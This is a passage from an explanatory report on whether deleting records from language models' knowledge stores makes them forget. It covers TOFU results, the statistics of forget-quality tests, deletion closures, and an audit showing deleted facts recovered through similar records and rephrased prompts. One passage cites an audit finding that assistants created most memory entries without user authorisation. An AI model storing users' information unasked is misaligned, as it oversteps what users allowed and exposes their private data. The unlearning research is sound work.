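The main baseline in both Cornell experiments is negative preference optimization (NPO), which edits the model's weights. It trains the model away from the answers to be forgotten by treating them as examples of what not to say. Simpler methods raise the loss on those answers, which often wrecks the model. Zhao and colleagues chose NPO because it is more stable and had the strongest results on TOFU among the methods they reviewed.

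For this test, Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary small model, rather than one they had pre-trained from scratch. They taught it to make lookups with some annotated Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned it on TOFU with the facts masked. GPT-4o had marked the facts in all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, and those facts went into the store. To make the system forget the ten authors, the researchers deleted those authors' entries and did nothing else.

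After the deletion, forget quality was above 0.05 and model utility did not fall. NPO reduced utility and damaged what the model had learned about authors it was supposed to remember. Zhao and colleagues also had to run NPO for several rounds of training with access to the data to be kept, while the deletion needed neither.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with one of their own models, which had learned from the start of pre-training to look facts up. They added the fictional authors to a store built from Wikipedia, fine-tuned the model, and deleted the entries for the ten authors. Forget quality was again above 0.05, with no loss of utility. This is the better test of the design because the model went through the full training procedure.

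The comparisons with NPO are less fair than they look. Feldman and colleagues ran NPO on SmolLM2-360M, which is the same size as their own model but was trained on about 40 times as much text. Zhao and colleagues warn that probability-based measures, including the truth ratio, aren't directly comparable between their system and NPO, because their system's reference answers contain lookups. Forget quality can still show how close each method came to its own retain-only model, but it would be a mistake to rank the methods by it.

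NPO also isn't the best weight-editing method on every version of the test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for another training-based method when the model has to forget 1% of the authors. The advantage of deletion that these experiments support best is its lack of side effects. Deleting ten authors' entries doesn't change the weights or anyone else's entries, so it would be surprising if utility had fallen.

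### What a p-value above 0.05 leaves open

Zhao and colleagues describe a forget quality above 0.05 as ideal forgetting. Feldman and colleagues say, more carefully, that people commonly read such a value as a failure to reject the hypothesis that the two models behave similarly. The second reading is right, because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the test may have been too small to detect one.

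The smallest difference the test can detect depends on the number of questions. The last column gives the approximate gap $D$ needed for a p-value below 0.05.

| Share to forget | Authors | Questions | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 0.10 |

Suppose a system still leaks the answers to 20 of the 200 questions after the deletion, and its truth ratios on the other 180 are identical to the retain-only model's. Those 20 answers can move the curve by at most 0.10. The p-value is therefore at least 0.27, and the system passes the test easily even though one fact in ten has survived. With 2,000 questions, a gap of 0.10 would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The rival method's score of 0.99 came from 40 questions, where even a large leak could go unnoticed.

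The test also compares only the overall spread of truth ratios and ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so a leak on one question can cancel out an unusually bad guess on another. And it assumes that the answers are independent, although they come in groups of 20 about the same person. If a system tends to leak either everything about an author or nothing, a tester learns little more from 200 questions than from ten, one per author.

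More questions would help, but a bigger test that finds no difference still wouldn't show that the models are equal. Researchers can use an equivalence test instead. They decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, assume the real difference is larger, and claim equivalence only if the data rule that assumption out.

For example, suppose the researchers would accept a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. The system gets 3% of answers right after deletion, and so does a control that never had the facts. With 200 questions for each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to +2.8 points. A leak of two points is still quite possible, so the researchers can't claim equivalence. With 2,000 questions for each, the interval runs from about −0.9 to +0.9 points, which is within the accepted difference, so they can. At TOFU's 20 questions per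 author, that would take 100 forgotten authors rather than ten, and more if answers about the same author tend to be right or wrong together.

The Cornell results are still good evidence that deletion removed most of the systems' knowledge about these authors. If it had left most of the facts accessible, the gap would have been far larger than 0.14, and the test would almost certainly have detected it. But the results are only weak evidence that deletion removed everything, which may matter a lot to someone whose address is in the store.

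TOFU is also an easy case for deletion. The model sees the fictional authors only in fine-tuning, while facts about real people can appear in pre-training many times, in different wordings. Zhao and colleagues assume that the store contains everything there is to know about the authors. The test also involves forgetting whole people, so the system deletes every record about an author at once. It doesn't cover someone like Karsten, who wants one fact deleted while the rest of her records stay.

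The designers accept that some knowledge remains in the weights, and Zhao and colleagues' models could still complete some factual statements with the store switched off. One likely cause is that the marking software misses some facts. Feldman and colleagues checked the start of 25 Wikipedia articles with an AI model's help and found that the software had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If the rate is similar across the rest of Wikipedia, their training text probably contains millions of unmasked facts, and the store may have no record of them to delete.

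## The case that deletion closes only one route

Critics of the designers' position accept that deleting a record removes it, but deny that this makes the system forget the fact. They treat forgetting as a property of the whole system, and the deletion changes only one part of it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI assistants that keep information between conversations, states that a request to forget has to reach everything the system derived from the information, "or it is only a retrieval edit".

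This worry comes mainly from stores that the system itself adds to. The Cornell model only reads its store, but an assistant also writes to its own, turning conversations into notes and notes into summaries. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries in real assistants' memories, which found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation. A user who deletes the one note they remember may leave many others they never knew about.

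### Deleting, suppressing and unlearning

Xu and colleagues give the fullest version of this case. In their terms, data deletion removes a source record, and suppression, as with the filter on "Aldermouth", only blocks an answer. System-level unlearning requires the operator to change every component the request covers, along with whatever depends on it, and then check that the fact stays gone through later use and updates.

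Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for a removal that succeeds in one place while another route covered by the request still exposes the fact, lets someone reconstruct it, or leads the system to act on it. For example, retraining might clear a fact from the weights while a search still finds it in a document. Deleting the document, in turn, leaves the weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues accept that limited memory language models keep factual values outside the weights by design, but they say this supports a claim about that architecture, not a general claim that deletion erases knowledge from weights.

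### Working out what has to go

Suppose Karsten told an assistant that she lived at 12 Quay Street. The software saved this as a record and later used it to write a profile summary. It used the summary to answer a question about a delivery, then stored the reply in a cache to reuse for similar questions. Karsten has since moved and asks the operator to make the assistant forget the old address.

Xu and colleagues use an old address that spreads in this way to illustrate their rule for what has to go. The rule defines a deletion closure, the full set of records and derived copies that a complete deletion has to cover:

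$$\mathrm{Cl}_t(r)=\mathrm{Seed}_t(T_r;B_r)\,\cup\,\mathrm{Desc}_t\big(\mathrm{Seed}_t(T_r;B_r);B_r\big)\,\cup\,\mathrm{Restore}_t(T_r;B_r)$$

Here $r$ is the request, $t$ the time, $T_r$ the target (the old address) and $B_r$ the boundary (the parts of the system the request covers). The seed is everything that holds the target directly. The descendants, $\mathrm{Desc}$, are everything the system made from the seed, directly or indirectly. $\mathrm{Restore}$ contains anything that could bring the address or its descendants back.

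| What the system holds | Place in the closure |
|---|---|
| Record: Karsten lives at 12 Quay Street | Seed |
| Profile summary written from the record | Descendant |
| Cached reply written from the summary | Descendant |
| Last night's backup of the store | Restorable |
| Note: Karsten lives above the Bluebell Bakery | Only if the request covers it |

If the operator deletes only the record, the result is split forgetting, because a similar question about a delivery can still bring up the cached reply. Deleting the summary and the reply as well fixes this, but the address returns if the store crashes and the operator restores last night's backup. The operator therefore also has to delete the backup or remove the address from it. Some items fit more than one part of the formula, such as the summary, which both states the address and comes from the record, but a union counts each item only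 once.

The note about the bakery is a harder case. Anyone can work out the address from the note by looking up where the bakery is, but the software didn't derive the note from the address record. Xu and colleagues include independent facts like this only when the request includes them.

The formula defines the set but doesn't provide a way to find it. To find it, the operator needs a history of which item came from which. Ohrimenko (2026) points out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that deleting only the messages that match a request isn't enough, because later messages depend on them. Xu and colleagues say that nobody can claim to have found the whole set without a full history. But a history can itself preserve the information that someone wants deleted. Ding and colleagues write that a log nobody can alter is good for auditing but makes deletion impossible, while merging notes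 into summaries often destroys the history needed for deletion.

### What an incomplete deletion leaves behind

Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leftover, or residue:

- **Content residue** is information that someone can still read, such as the address in the profile summary.
- **Behavioural residue** influences decisions. The assistant might keep suggesting shops near Quay Street because it once made a plan around the address, even if the plan no longer mentions it.
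- **Derivational residue** lets someone rebuild the fact. A summary might say that Karsten's workshop is two doors from the harbour office, which is enough to find it on a map.

Deleting the original record removes only readable content, and only from that one place. A search for "12 Quay Street" would find other readable copies but neither of the other two kinds of leftover. A leftover can belong to more than one kind, since a user who sees enough suggestions for shops on the same corner can guess the address the assistant is using for Karsten.

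Behavioural residue is the hardest to judge, because a suggestion that seems to reflect the deleted fact may have another explanation. The model might suggest shops near Quay Street because they are the best in town. To find out, a tester would need to compare its suggestions with those of a control model that was never exposed to the fact.

### Removing information and preventing an answer

A second argument doesn't depend on derived copies. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers in machine learning, law and policy, argues that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing the effect of particular data from a model and keeping particular content out of its answers, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

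Nobody can delete a single fact from a model's weights as they could from a database. This is one of their reasons, but it favours the Cornell design.

Their other main reason, which is harder for the designers to answer, is that a model can produce information nobody gave it. Suppose a developer removes one person's data and retrains from scratch, but the training data still covers many similar people. A user then supplies that person's address and a few other details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about the others. The removal was perfect by the usual standard for training data, but the model still reveals the private fact.

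Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in its training data only in people's own photographs, but the model could still draw him on request. Removing more data might prevent this, but it is hard to know how much to remove. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue, but this would also remove a lot of material that nobody objected to.

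Preventing an answer can also conflict with removing the information. A filter that keeps Spiderman out of a model's pictures has to recognise Spiderman. A filter that blocks "12 Quay Street" has to store the address or something computed from it, so the information also survives in the filter.

Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request under European data protection law may have nothing to do with what a model can output. In that case, removing the record might be what the person asked for, and it would be a separate problem if the model later guessed the fact correctly. Their argument therefore counts much more against the claim that deletion stops the model from giving the answer than against the claim that it removes the data.

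### Whether a deletion could ever finish

The critics' standard may be impossible to meet if it counts every source that could imply a fact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), who argue in *Position* for a narrower use of the word "unlearning", ask whether a system made to forget that Paris is the capital of France would also have to avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris could recover the fact from that sentence.

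Databases have the same problem even without a language model. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, describe a table of five employees from which someone wants to delete one engineer's salary band, B4. The engineer's job level stays in the table, and all three other employees at that level are in B4, so the deleted value is easy to guess. Deleting the level as well still leaves the team and job title. Three other engineers share both, and two of them are in B4.

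Even the extra deletions can reveal information. Suppose that team and title predict salary only when it is in band B3 or higher, and the software deletes them only when they predict it. Anyone who sees a row with both cells blank can then infer that the missing salary is probably B3 or higher.

Deleting only the copies derived from a fact can also erase a lot of other information. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a system that makes each derived memory unreadable once any of its sources is gone. When the model summarized each session and also read earlier summaries, a typical summary depended on more than a hundred messages, so forgetting 1% of messages erased 74.8% of derived memories. The loss depends heavily on how the assistant takes notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which forgetting 1% of messages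 erased only 3.8% of derived memories, because the model wrote each one from a window of four messages.

Some dependencies are impossible to trace. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) describes a website that turns each user's real name into a pseudonym using a secret, reversible rule. Suppose Maud Karsten registers and becomes "K7Q2". She then opens a second account under the name "K7Q2" and deletes the first. The website erases the first account completely, but reversing the rule on the second account's name still gives "Maud Karsten". The website could not detect that the two accounts were linked.

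Garg and colleagues still defend a strict standard called leave-no-trace. After a deletion, the company's records and everything that outsiders have seen should be nearly the same as if the person had never shared the data. They avoid the pseudonym problem by assuming that users don't pass information on in this way. Even so, the standard forbids the company from showing the data to anyone else before the deletion, because deletion can't undo what outsiders have seen. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that no public bulletin board could comply, because people post messages there for others to read.

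### What a declared boundary gives away

Xu and colleagues keep deletion from becoming an endless task by limiting every claim of removal to a declared boundary. A request must specify what information to remove, which parts of the system to cover and how long the removal must last. The operator then tests the known routes within that boundary, and a pass is evidence of removal only for the routes, conditions and times tested. Lin and colleagues similarly define "verified forgetting" as a limit, chosen before testing, on how often a declared set of probes may expose the deleted content.

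Others set different standards. Cohen and colleagues require that, after a deletion, a company's behaviour and records no longer depend on the person's data, except where the data has already affected other people. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, his copy may stay. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that, after a deletion, someone should be able to infer no more about the value than they could before the system stored it. If the bakery note was already in the store when Karsten gave her address, this standard would let the note stay, even though it reveals the address.

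Chakraborty and colleagues also show how to state what a boundary leaves out. Let $V$ be the data that remains visible and $P$ the pattern of deletions. Let $\Sigma$ be the rules of inference that the operator has listed, and $\Sigma^*$ all the rules that really hold. Then

$$\mathrm{Leak}(V,P;\Sigma^*)\le \mathrm{Leak}(V,P;\Sigma)+\mathrm{Slack}(V,P;\Sigma^*\setminus\Sigma)$$

The operator can control the first term on the right. The second term, the slack, accounts for the rules that nobody listed. If the operator never thought of looking up the bakery, that route is part of the slack, so a guarantee about the first term doesn't cover it.

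Making claims relative to a boundary does concede a point to the designers, because whether a system has forgotten something then depends partly on what someone asked for. If Karsten asks the operator of the small store to delete every record that states her birthplace, deleting records 1 and 2 is enough. Record 3 doesn't derive from either of them, so it falls outside the closure unless her request covers it. The operator could then correctly report a complete deletion even though the route through the hospital is still open. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this gap, in which ordinary messages can together imply a secret even after the system has deleted the secret's disclosure and everything derived from it.

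Yoon and colleagues take a position that favors the designers even more. They argue that how far a closure should extend is a policy choice that the data doesn't determine. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model match one trained only on the retained data, so a correct answer isn't a failure if the same information appears in data that the developer may keep. Their definition applies to training data, but the same reasoning would excuse an answer that the system works out from records 3 and 4.

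Under Xu and colleagues' framework, the critics are still right that designers can't limit the boundary to the store just because deletion works well there. The request determines which parts of the system are covered, and that boundary stays fixed. An operator who finds the address in the cache can't then declare that the cache was never included. A backup that the operator can't inspect is also still covered, and the operator has to report it as unresolved. If the request is that nobody should be able to get the fact out of the system, the designers also have to check the weights and the remaining records.

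In practice, though, few people would mention caches and backups in a request. Karsten would probably just ask the assistant to forget her old address, and someone at the company would decide what that covers. Raeesi and Roed conclude that, for the Cornell model, the database administrator determines where forgetting stops more than the model does. The person who decides how much to forget may therefore also benefit from keeping the scope narrow. When a request names a fact rather than a document, it is safer to read it as covering independent records that reveal the fact, because the person presumably cares about the fact coming out, not its source.

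The Cornell design has an advantage even by the critics' standard. Its operator can list every triplet in the store, and the model doesn't write new ones while it runs, so there are no summaries of summaries to trace. Finding every combination of triplets that implies a fact would still be very hard, because the store holds 54.6 million of them.

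## An experiment that deletes a fact and traces where the answer comes from

Raeesi and Roed's audit, published in July 2026, tests whether other records in a store can substitute for a deleted one. They used the released Cornell model with 382 million weights, deleted facts from its store, and logged which records the search software found each time the model answered.

The same model had already done well on TOFU, where Zhao and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.70, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Raeesi and Roed object that TOFU's store is easy because it contains little that could substitute for a deleted record, so they built harder stores.

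### Three conditions

They kept the weights fixed and asked about each fact under three conditions:

1. The record is in the store, and the model can look it up.
2. The record is gone, but the model can still look things up.
3. The record is gone and lookup is off, so a search returns only the word "unknown".

Suppose the deleted record says that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. If the model names the capital correctly while the record is present, the question can elicit the fact, so a later failure is informative. If the model still answers correctly after the deletion but fails once lookup is off, the answer depended on something else in the store. If it answers correctly with lookup off, the answer came from the weights or from a lucky guess.

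Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) propose a similar before-and-after audit for ordinary retrieval-augmented systems. They point out that a duty not to disclose usually concerns a fact, but operators enforce it by removing documents or restricting access to them, so the system may still state the fact. Raeesi and Roed's lookup-off condition also separates the store's contribution from that of the weights.

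A store can hold the same fact under several names, so deleting a single triplet would have been too weak a test. Raeesi and Roed deleted every triplet whose subject, relation and object all matched the target's, allowing for aliases. If the software matched "M. Karsten" to Maud Karsten and "Born In" to "Birthplace", this would remove records 1 and 2 from the violin maker's store but leave record 3, which names the hospital.

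Let $o$ be the right answer about a fact $f$, and let $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ be the system's answers after the deletion, with lookup on and off. The audit computes two numbers for each fact:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{off}}(f)=o\right]$$

$$R(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{on}}(f)=o \ \text{ and } \ Y_{\text{off}}(f)\neq o\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. $L$ is leakage from the weights. $R$, which Raeesi and Roed call retrieval-mediated correctness, is 1 when the system gets a fact right only with the help of the store. Averaging either number over many facts gives a rate.

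A third number uses the log of candidate records:

$$A(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{on}}(f)=o \ \text{ and no candidate in the log matches } f\right]$$

Its average is the retrieval artifact rate, which counts the right answers the system gave when the search found records resembling the deleted fact but no copy of it.

### Four kinds of store

Besides the released store, Raeesi and Roed used twelve small stores they made themselves, each with roughly 100 to 240 facts. Four covered countries, four politicians and four sports. The four stores in each domain differ in what surrounds the fact to be deleted.

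| Type | What surrounds the deleted fact | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain facts, with no other route to the answer | 3.7% |
| Alias | The same fact under other names | 6.2% |
| Noise | Other records with the same answer | 13.6% |
| Collision | Similar records with different answers | 7.2% |

On the released store, the rate was 0.7%.

In the countries Noise store, deleting the triplet "United States, Capital, Washington, D.C." leaves "Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C." in place, because the deletion rule doesn't remove triplets with a different subject and relation. When the model queries the store for the capital, the search returns this record as the closest remaining match, and the system answers "Washington, D.C." This is rerouted recovery, a correct answer about a deleted fact that the system reaches through other records.

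In the Collision store, the closest remaining fact is "United States, Largest City, New York City", and the system answers "New York City". This answer is wrong, but the system has not recovered the deleted fact.

The Noise stores mix two kinds of surviving record. Some nearly restate the deleted fact, as a record of the seat of government does for the capital. Others state a different fact that happens to have the same answer. In one of Raeesi and Roed's examples, the deleted fact is who the 47th US president is, and a surviving record names the 45th. Both are Donald Trump, so a system that confuses the two records gives the right answer by coincidence. Whether either case counts as a failure to forget depends on what someone wanted forgotten.

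### How many facts came back

Raeesi and Roed phrased each question in six ways. The plainest prompt asks directly, for example, why Geri Halliwell is famous. The others reword the question, add a sentence of context, give the model a sentence to complete, start a short profile for it to continue, or first show it two other questions with their answers.

The total of 12,228 deletions across the 13 stores includes each fact once for every prompt, so it represents 2,038 facts, each tested with six prompts. Some facts, including the one about Washington, also appear in more than one store.

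The rates they publish for each store and prompt are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts. Here are the 3,120 tests on the Noise stores:

| After the deletion | Right with lookup off | Wrong with lookup off |
|---|---|---|
| Right with lookup on | 2 | 418 |
| Wrong with lookup on | 3 | 2,697 |

$R$ is 418 out of 3,120, or 13.4%. $L$ is 5 out of 3,120, or about 0.2%. The published 13.6% is their sum. That is slightly more than the share of right answers with lookup on, because three of the five leaked answers turned wrong when the search supplied a record. If $c$ is the number of such cases and $n$ the number of tests, then

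$$p_{\text{on}}=L+R-\frac{c}{n}$$

where $p_{\text{on}}$ is the share of right answers with lookup on. Here it is 13.5%, so the difference hardly matters.

The comparison between 418 and 3 is the best evidence in the audit. If lookup made no difference, facts would be right only with lookup on about as often as only with lookup off. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives a p-value below 0.001 for each of the four types of store. The test assumes that the cases are independent, but six questions about the same fact are not, so the true p-values are probably larger. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain a split of 418 to 3.

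On the released store the split was only 4 to 0, and the p-value was 0.125. Raeesi and Roed attribute this to the small number of cases, which seems right.

With lookup off, the model gave the right answer in just 0.11% of all tests. Nearly everything that survived therefore depended on the store.

### Why two of the numbers had to match

Raeesi and Roed report that $R$ and the artifact rate agree almost everywhere, which they take as a sign that surviving answers come mostly from near neighbours of the deleted record. But they prove that the two must agree if the deletion is complete and nothing leaks from the weights.

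If the deletion is complete, no matching record is left in the store, so none can appear in the log, and the second condition in $A(f)$ always holds. If nothing leaks, the system never answers correctly with lookup off, so the second condition in $R(f)$ always holds too. $A(f)$ and $R(f)$ are then each 1 exactly when the system answers correctly with lookup on, so $A(f)=R(f)$ for every fact.

The deletion rule removed all the matching records and leakage was close to zero, so the agreement was inevitable and isn't a separate finding. It would have appeared whether 1% or 90% of the facts had survived.

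The two rates differ in only two of the 78 combinations of store and prompt, both with direct questions about sports. In those tests, the model got three facts right both with lookup on and with lookup off. $A$ includes these facts, but $R$ excludes them because the model didn't need the store.

The agreement offers a limited check on the deletion software. If the software had missed a matching record, that record could have turned up in the log, and the artifact rate would have been lower than $R$. But this check can't find gaps in the list of aliases if the same list determines both which records are deleted and which count as matches. Suppose the list doesn't connect "M. Karsten" with "Maud Karsten". Record 2 then survives the deletion and supplies "Aldermouth", and the audit counts this undeleted copy as a near neighbour. Some of the recoveries in the Alias stores could have happened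 this way.

### One store accounts for most of the Noise result

The survival rates for the four types are averages over the three domains, which turn out to be very unlike one another. Here is the share of tests in which the store brought a deleted fact back:

| Type | Countries | Politicians | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.8% | 4.9% | Invalid |
| Alias | 13.5% | 5.1% | Invalid |
| Noise | 34.9% | Invalid | 4.3% |
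| Collision | 12.6% | 6.1% | 3.2% |

On the three stores marked "Invalid", the system hardly ever gave the right answer even before the deletion. Raeesi and Roed scored the answers by word overlap using token F1, which is 0% if an answer shares no words with the right one and 100% if the words are the same. With every record present, the score for any prompt was at most 0.1% on the politicians Noise and sports Alias stores, and at most 1% on the sports Base store. Deleting a record can't make such a system forget anything, so we can't learn anything about deletion from a survival rate near zero on these stores.

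The problem probably comes from these particular stores or from how the software read them. With the politicians Base store, the same model scored between 28% and 68%, depending on the prompt.

Leaving out the invalid stores raises the average for Noise from about 13% to about 20%. Base rises to 4.8% and Alias to 8.9%, while Collision stays at 7.1%. So the published averages understate how often facts came back, especially in the Noise stores.

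But the evidence that noise itself causes the recoveries also becomes narrower. Of the 418 recoveries, 377 came from the countries store. In sports, the rate for Noise was only slightly higher than for Collision, and there is no valid Base store for comparison. Records with the same answer quite plausibly bring deleted facts back, and the Washington example shows how. It is hard to say from one store of 180 facts about countries how often this would happen with other kinds of facts.

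The types also differ in size. For example, the countries Alias store has twice as many test facts as the Base store, and a larger store gives the search more neighbours to choose from. Some of the differences between the types may therefore come from size rather than the kind of records.

### The effect of the prompt

In the countries Noise store, between 23% and 46% of the deleted facts came back, depending on how the question was put.

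| Prompt | Facts brought back | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 45.6% | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Reworded question | 36.7% | 56.9% | 38.3% |
| Question with context | 37.8% | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| Sentence to complete | 32.2% | 43.9% | 32.8% |
| Profile to continue | 33.9% | 87.8% | 35.4% |
| Solved examples first | 23.3% | 30.9% | 24.1% |

The survival rate is calculated over all the deleted facts, including those the system couldn't answer before deletion, which makes deletion look more effective than it was. With direct questions, the score fell from 63.1% to 46.7%, so about three quarters of it remained. Solved examples had the lowest survival rate of the six, but they also had the lowest score before deletion, and 78% of that score remained. Only the profile prompt lost more than half of its score.

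Raeesi and Roed conclude that the prompt has little independent effect on how much of a deleted fact survives. Averaged over all the stores, the six prompts' scores ranged from about 17% to 57% before the deletion and only from 7% to 10% after it. But that average includes many stores where almost nothing survived under any prompt, which narrows the range. In the countries Noise store, the scores after deletion still ranged from 24% to 47%. A more careful conclusion is that the prompt's wording matters little unless the store offers another route to the answer, in which case it can matter a lot.

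Someone who wants to recover a deleted fact can keep rephrasing the question, so the most relevant number is the share of facts that come back under at least one prompt. That share is at least 46% in the countries Noise store, because direct questions alone brought back that many.

On the released store, the four recoveries each came from a different prompt. They could all involve the same fact or up to four different ones, so between 1 and 4 of the 100 facts came back at least once. A rate of 1% to 4% is still low, but it is less reassuring than 0.7% to someone who wants to delete one fact.

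Raeesi and Roed also leave an audit of the full store of 54.6 million triplets to future work, so their test of the released store presumably used only part of it. The same Wikipedia fact can enter the store in several wordings, so the full store may well contain many more records like the one about the seat of government, which could raise the rate.

### What the software does when nothing matches well

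The audit's software ran a second search whenever no record reached the usual similarity threshold of 0.6. This search accepted the nearest record regardless of its similarity, so the threshold had no effect. Raeesi and Roed suggest varying the threshold in later experiments, but this would change nothing unless they also switched off the second search.

The setting was fair, because Zhao and colleagues describe both returning the nearest record and returning "unknown" as current behaviour. Lookups also fail in ordinary use. When the team checked 50 lookups from a sentence-completion test by hand, the store had no suitable entry for 10% of them.

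Still, the setting gives up something the designers consider an advantage. Zhao and colleagues argue that a question about missing knowledge should cause a lookup failure that the software can detect. That failure would be the right outcome after a deletion, but the audit's software used the nearest available record instead.

This may have inflated the survival rates. Suppose that, after the deletion, the record about the seat of government has a similarity of 0.5 to the query about the capital. If the threshold were enforced, the model would get "unknown" and would almost certainly fail to name Washington. The second search instead gives it "Washington, D.C.", so the fact counts as having survived. If the similarity were 0.7, the fact would survive under either setting.

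The Base stores give some reason to think this happened. Raeesi and Roed designed them to have no alternative route to the answer, yet the model still gave the answer for nearly 5% of the deleted facts about countries and politicians. In a store of about 100 facts, the nearest record may be a poor match that happens to have the same answer. For example, a search for one country's official language might return the record of another country with the same official language.

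With the same store and prompts, a system that enforced the threshold would probably recover at most about as many answers as the lookup-on condition did. Matches of at least 0.6 would have the same effect as before, and every other search would return "unknown", as in the lookup-off condition, where the model was almost never right. How much lower the recovery rate would be depends on how many recoveries came from matches below 0.6, which the published rates don't separate. Listing the similarity of each returned record would show how many there were, without any new deletions.

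The second search would probably matter less in the full store. With 54.6 million triplets, some record is likely to reach the 0.6 threshold for most queries, so the software would rarely search again. But the full store also has more close substitutes for a deleted record, and enforcing the threshold would not exclude them.

### Two proposed remedies

Raeesi and Roed conclude that deletion has to cover more than aliases. They propose, among other things, also deleting every record within a certain similarity of the target. If the similarity cutoff were loose enough, deleting the record about the capital of the United States would also remove the one about the seat of government.

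Deleting nearby records as well might remove too much. "United States, Largest City" shares its subject with the deleted record and may be just as close to it, although nobody asked the system to forget New York. The operator could limit the damage by deleting only nearby records with the same answer. In the violin maker's store, this would keep record 5, which gives Tarrow as Karsten's home town.

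A radius around the deleted record also doesn't fully protect against a query worded differently. Cosine similarity measures an angle: 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, and 0.6 to about 53. Suppose the model's query has a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted record. Another record can be 53 degrees from the query, close enough for the software to accept, and as much as 79 degrees from the deleted record. That is a similarity of only

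$$\cos(26^\circ+53^\circ)\approx 0.19$$

To rule out every such case, the operator would have to delete everything with a similarity above 0.19, which could include a huge number of unrelated facts. That threshold covers the worst case, and a much smaller radius might catch most of the substitutes. But with the second search switched on, no radius would be enough, because the software would return the nearest record outside it.

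They also propose keeping one master record for each fact and storing other wordings as pointers to it. Record 2 would then point to record 1 instead of storing the birthplace itself. Deleting record 1 would remove the fact under both names, with no need to search for copies later.

The difficulty is recognising, as records enter the store, that two of them state the same fact. Zhao and colleagues told the models that marked up their training text to use specific, reusable labels for relations, but still ended up with 8.5 million different labels. A separate merging step might do better, but it would have to avoid merging different facts that look alike, since deleting one would then delete the other.

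Raeesi and Roed propose applying either remedy to the store and rerunning the audit to see how far $R$ falls. Both remedies suit a store of triplets. The audit didn't cover the newer model by Feldman and colleagues, where an operator could still delete nearby entries but would have no written subject and relation to check for aliases.

Neither remedy would work for a fact that can be inferred from two records together. The audit covered only single facts, so it didn't test inferences like the one through Fenwick Infirmary. Records 3 and 4 aren't rewordings of Karsten's birthplace, so they would keep their own master records.

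## Whether the model's weights still hold the deleted fact

Both remedies change only the store. If Karsten's birthplace is also in the weights, someone might still extract it after the operator deletes every record that reveals it. The published figures on this seem to conflict. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the Cornell model with 382 million weights still completed 38.5% of the factual statements with its store switched off. In the audit by Raeesi and Roed, the same model answered correctly 0.11% of the time with lookup off.

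### The designers' tests

Zhao and colleagues first examined returned values, the words that a lookup inserts into the text. They fine-tuned models on TOFU's fictional authors, either with these values masked from the training loss or by training on every token, and tracked the loss on the values. The loss stayed high throughout with masking but fell quickly without it as the model learned the facts.

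This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Because the mask covers that position, the model could have learned "Aldermouth" from elsewhere in the text and still predict it poorly at that position. Removing the lookup from the sentence and measuring the loss on the same word as ordinary text would be more informative.

They also switched off the store and repeated two accuracy tests. FactScore is the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a sentence. The ordinary models in this table have the same design and were trained on the same text, but without lookups.

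| Model | FactScore: ordinary | Store off | Store on | T-REx: ordinary | Store off | Store on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 10.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 design, 176M | 10.1 | 11.3 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 34.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-2 design, 355M | 14.4 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 design, 382M | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |

The largest model's FactScore drops from 31.9 to 12.8 without the store, so it needs the store to write accurate biographies. Over the four pairs, the ordinary models and the models without their store both average about 12, so the biographies give no sign that masking left fewer facts in the weights. The T-REx scores do suggest that it left fewer, since the models without their store average 35 and the ordinary models average 46.

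Feldman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their newer design. The table gives results for two models with 360 million weights, one trained on Wikipedia and the other mainly on a much larger collection of web text.

| Test | Wikipedia: ordinary | Store off | Store on | Web text: ordinary | Store off | Store on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 36.9 |
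| PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 46.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 | 50.6 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 21.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 |
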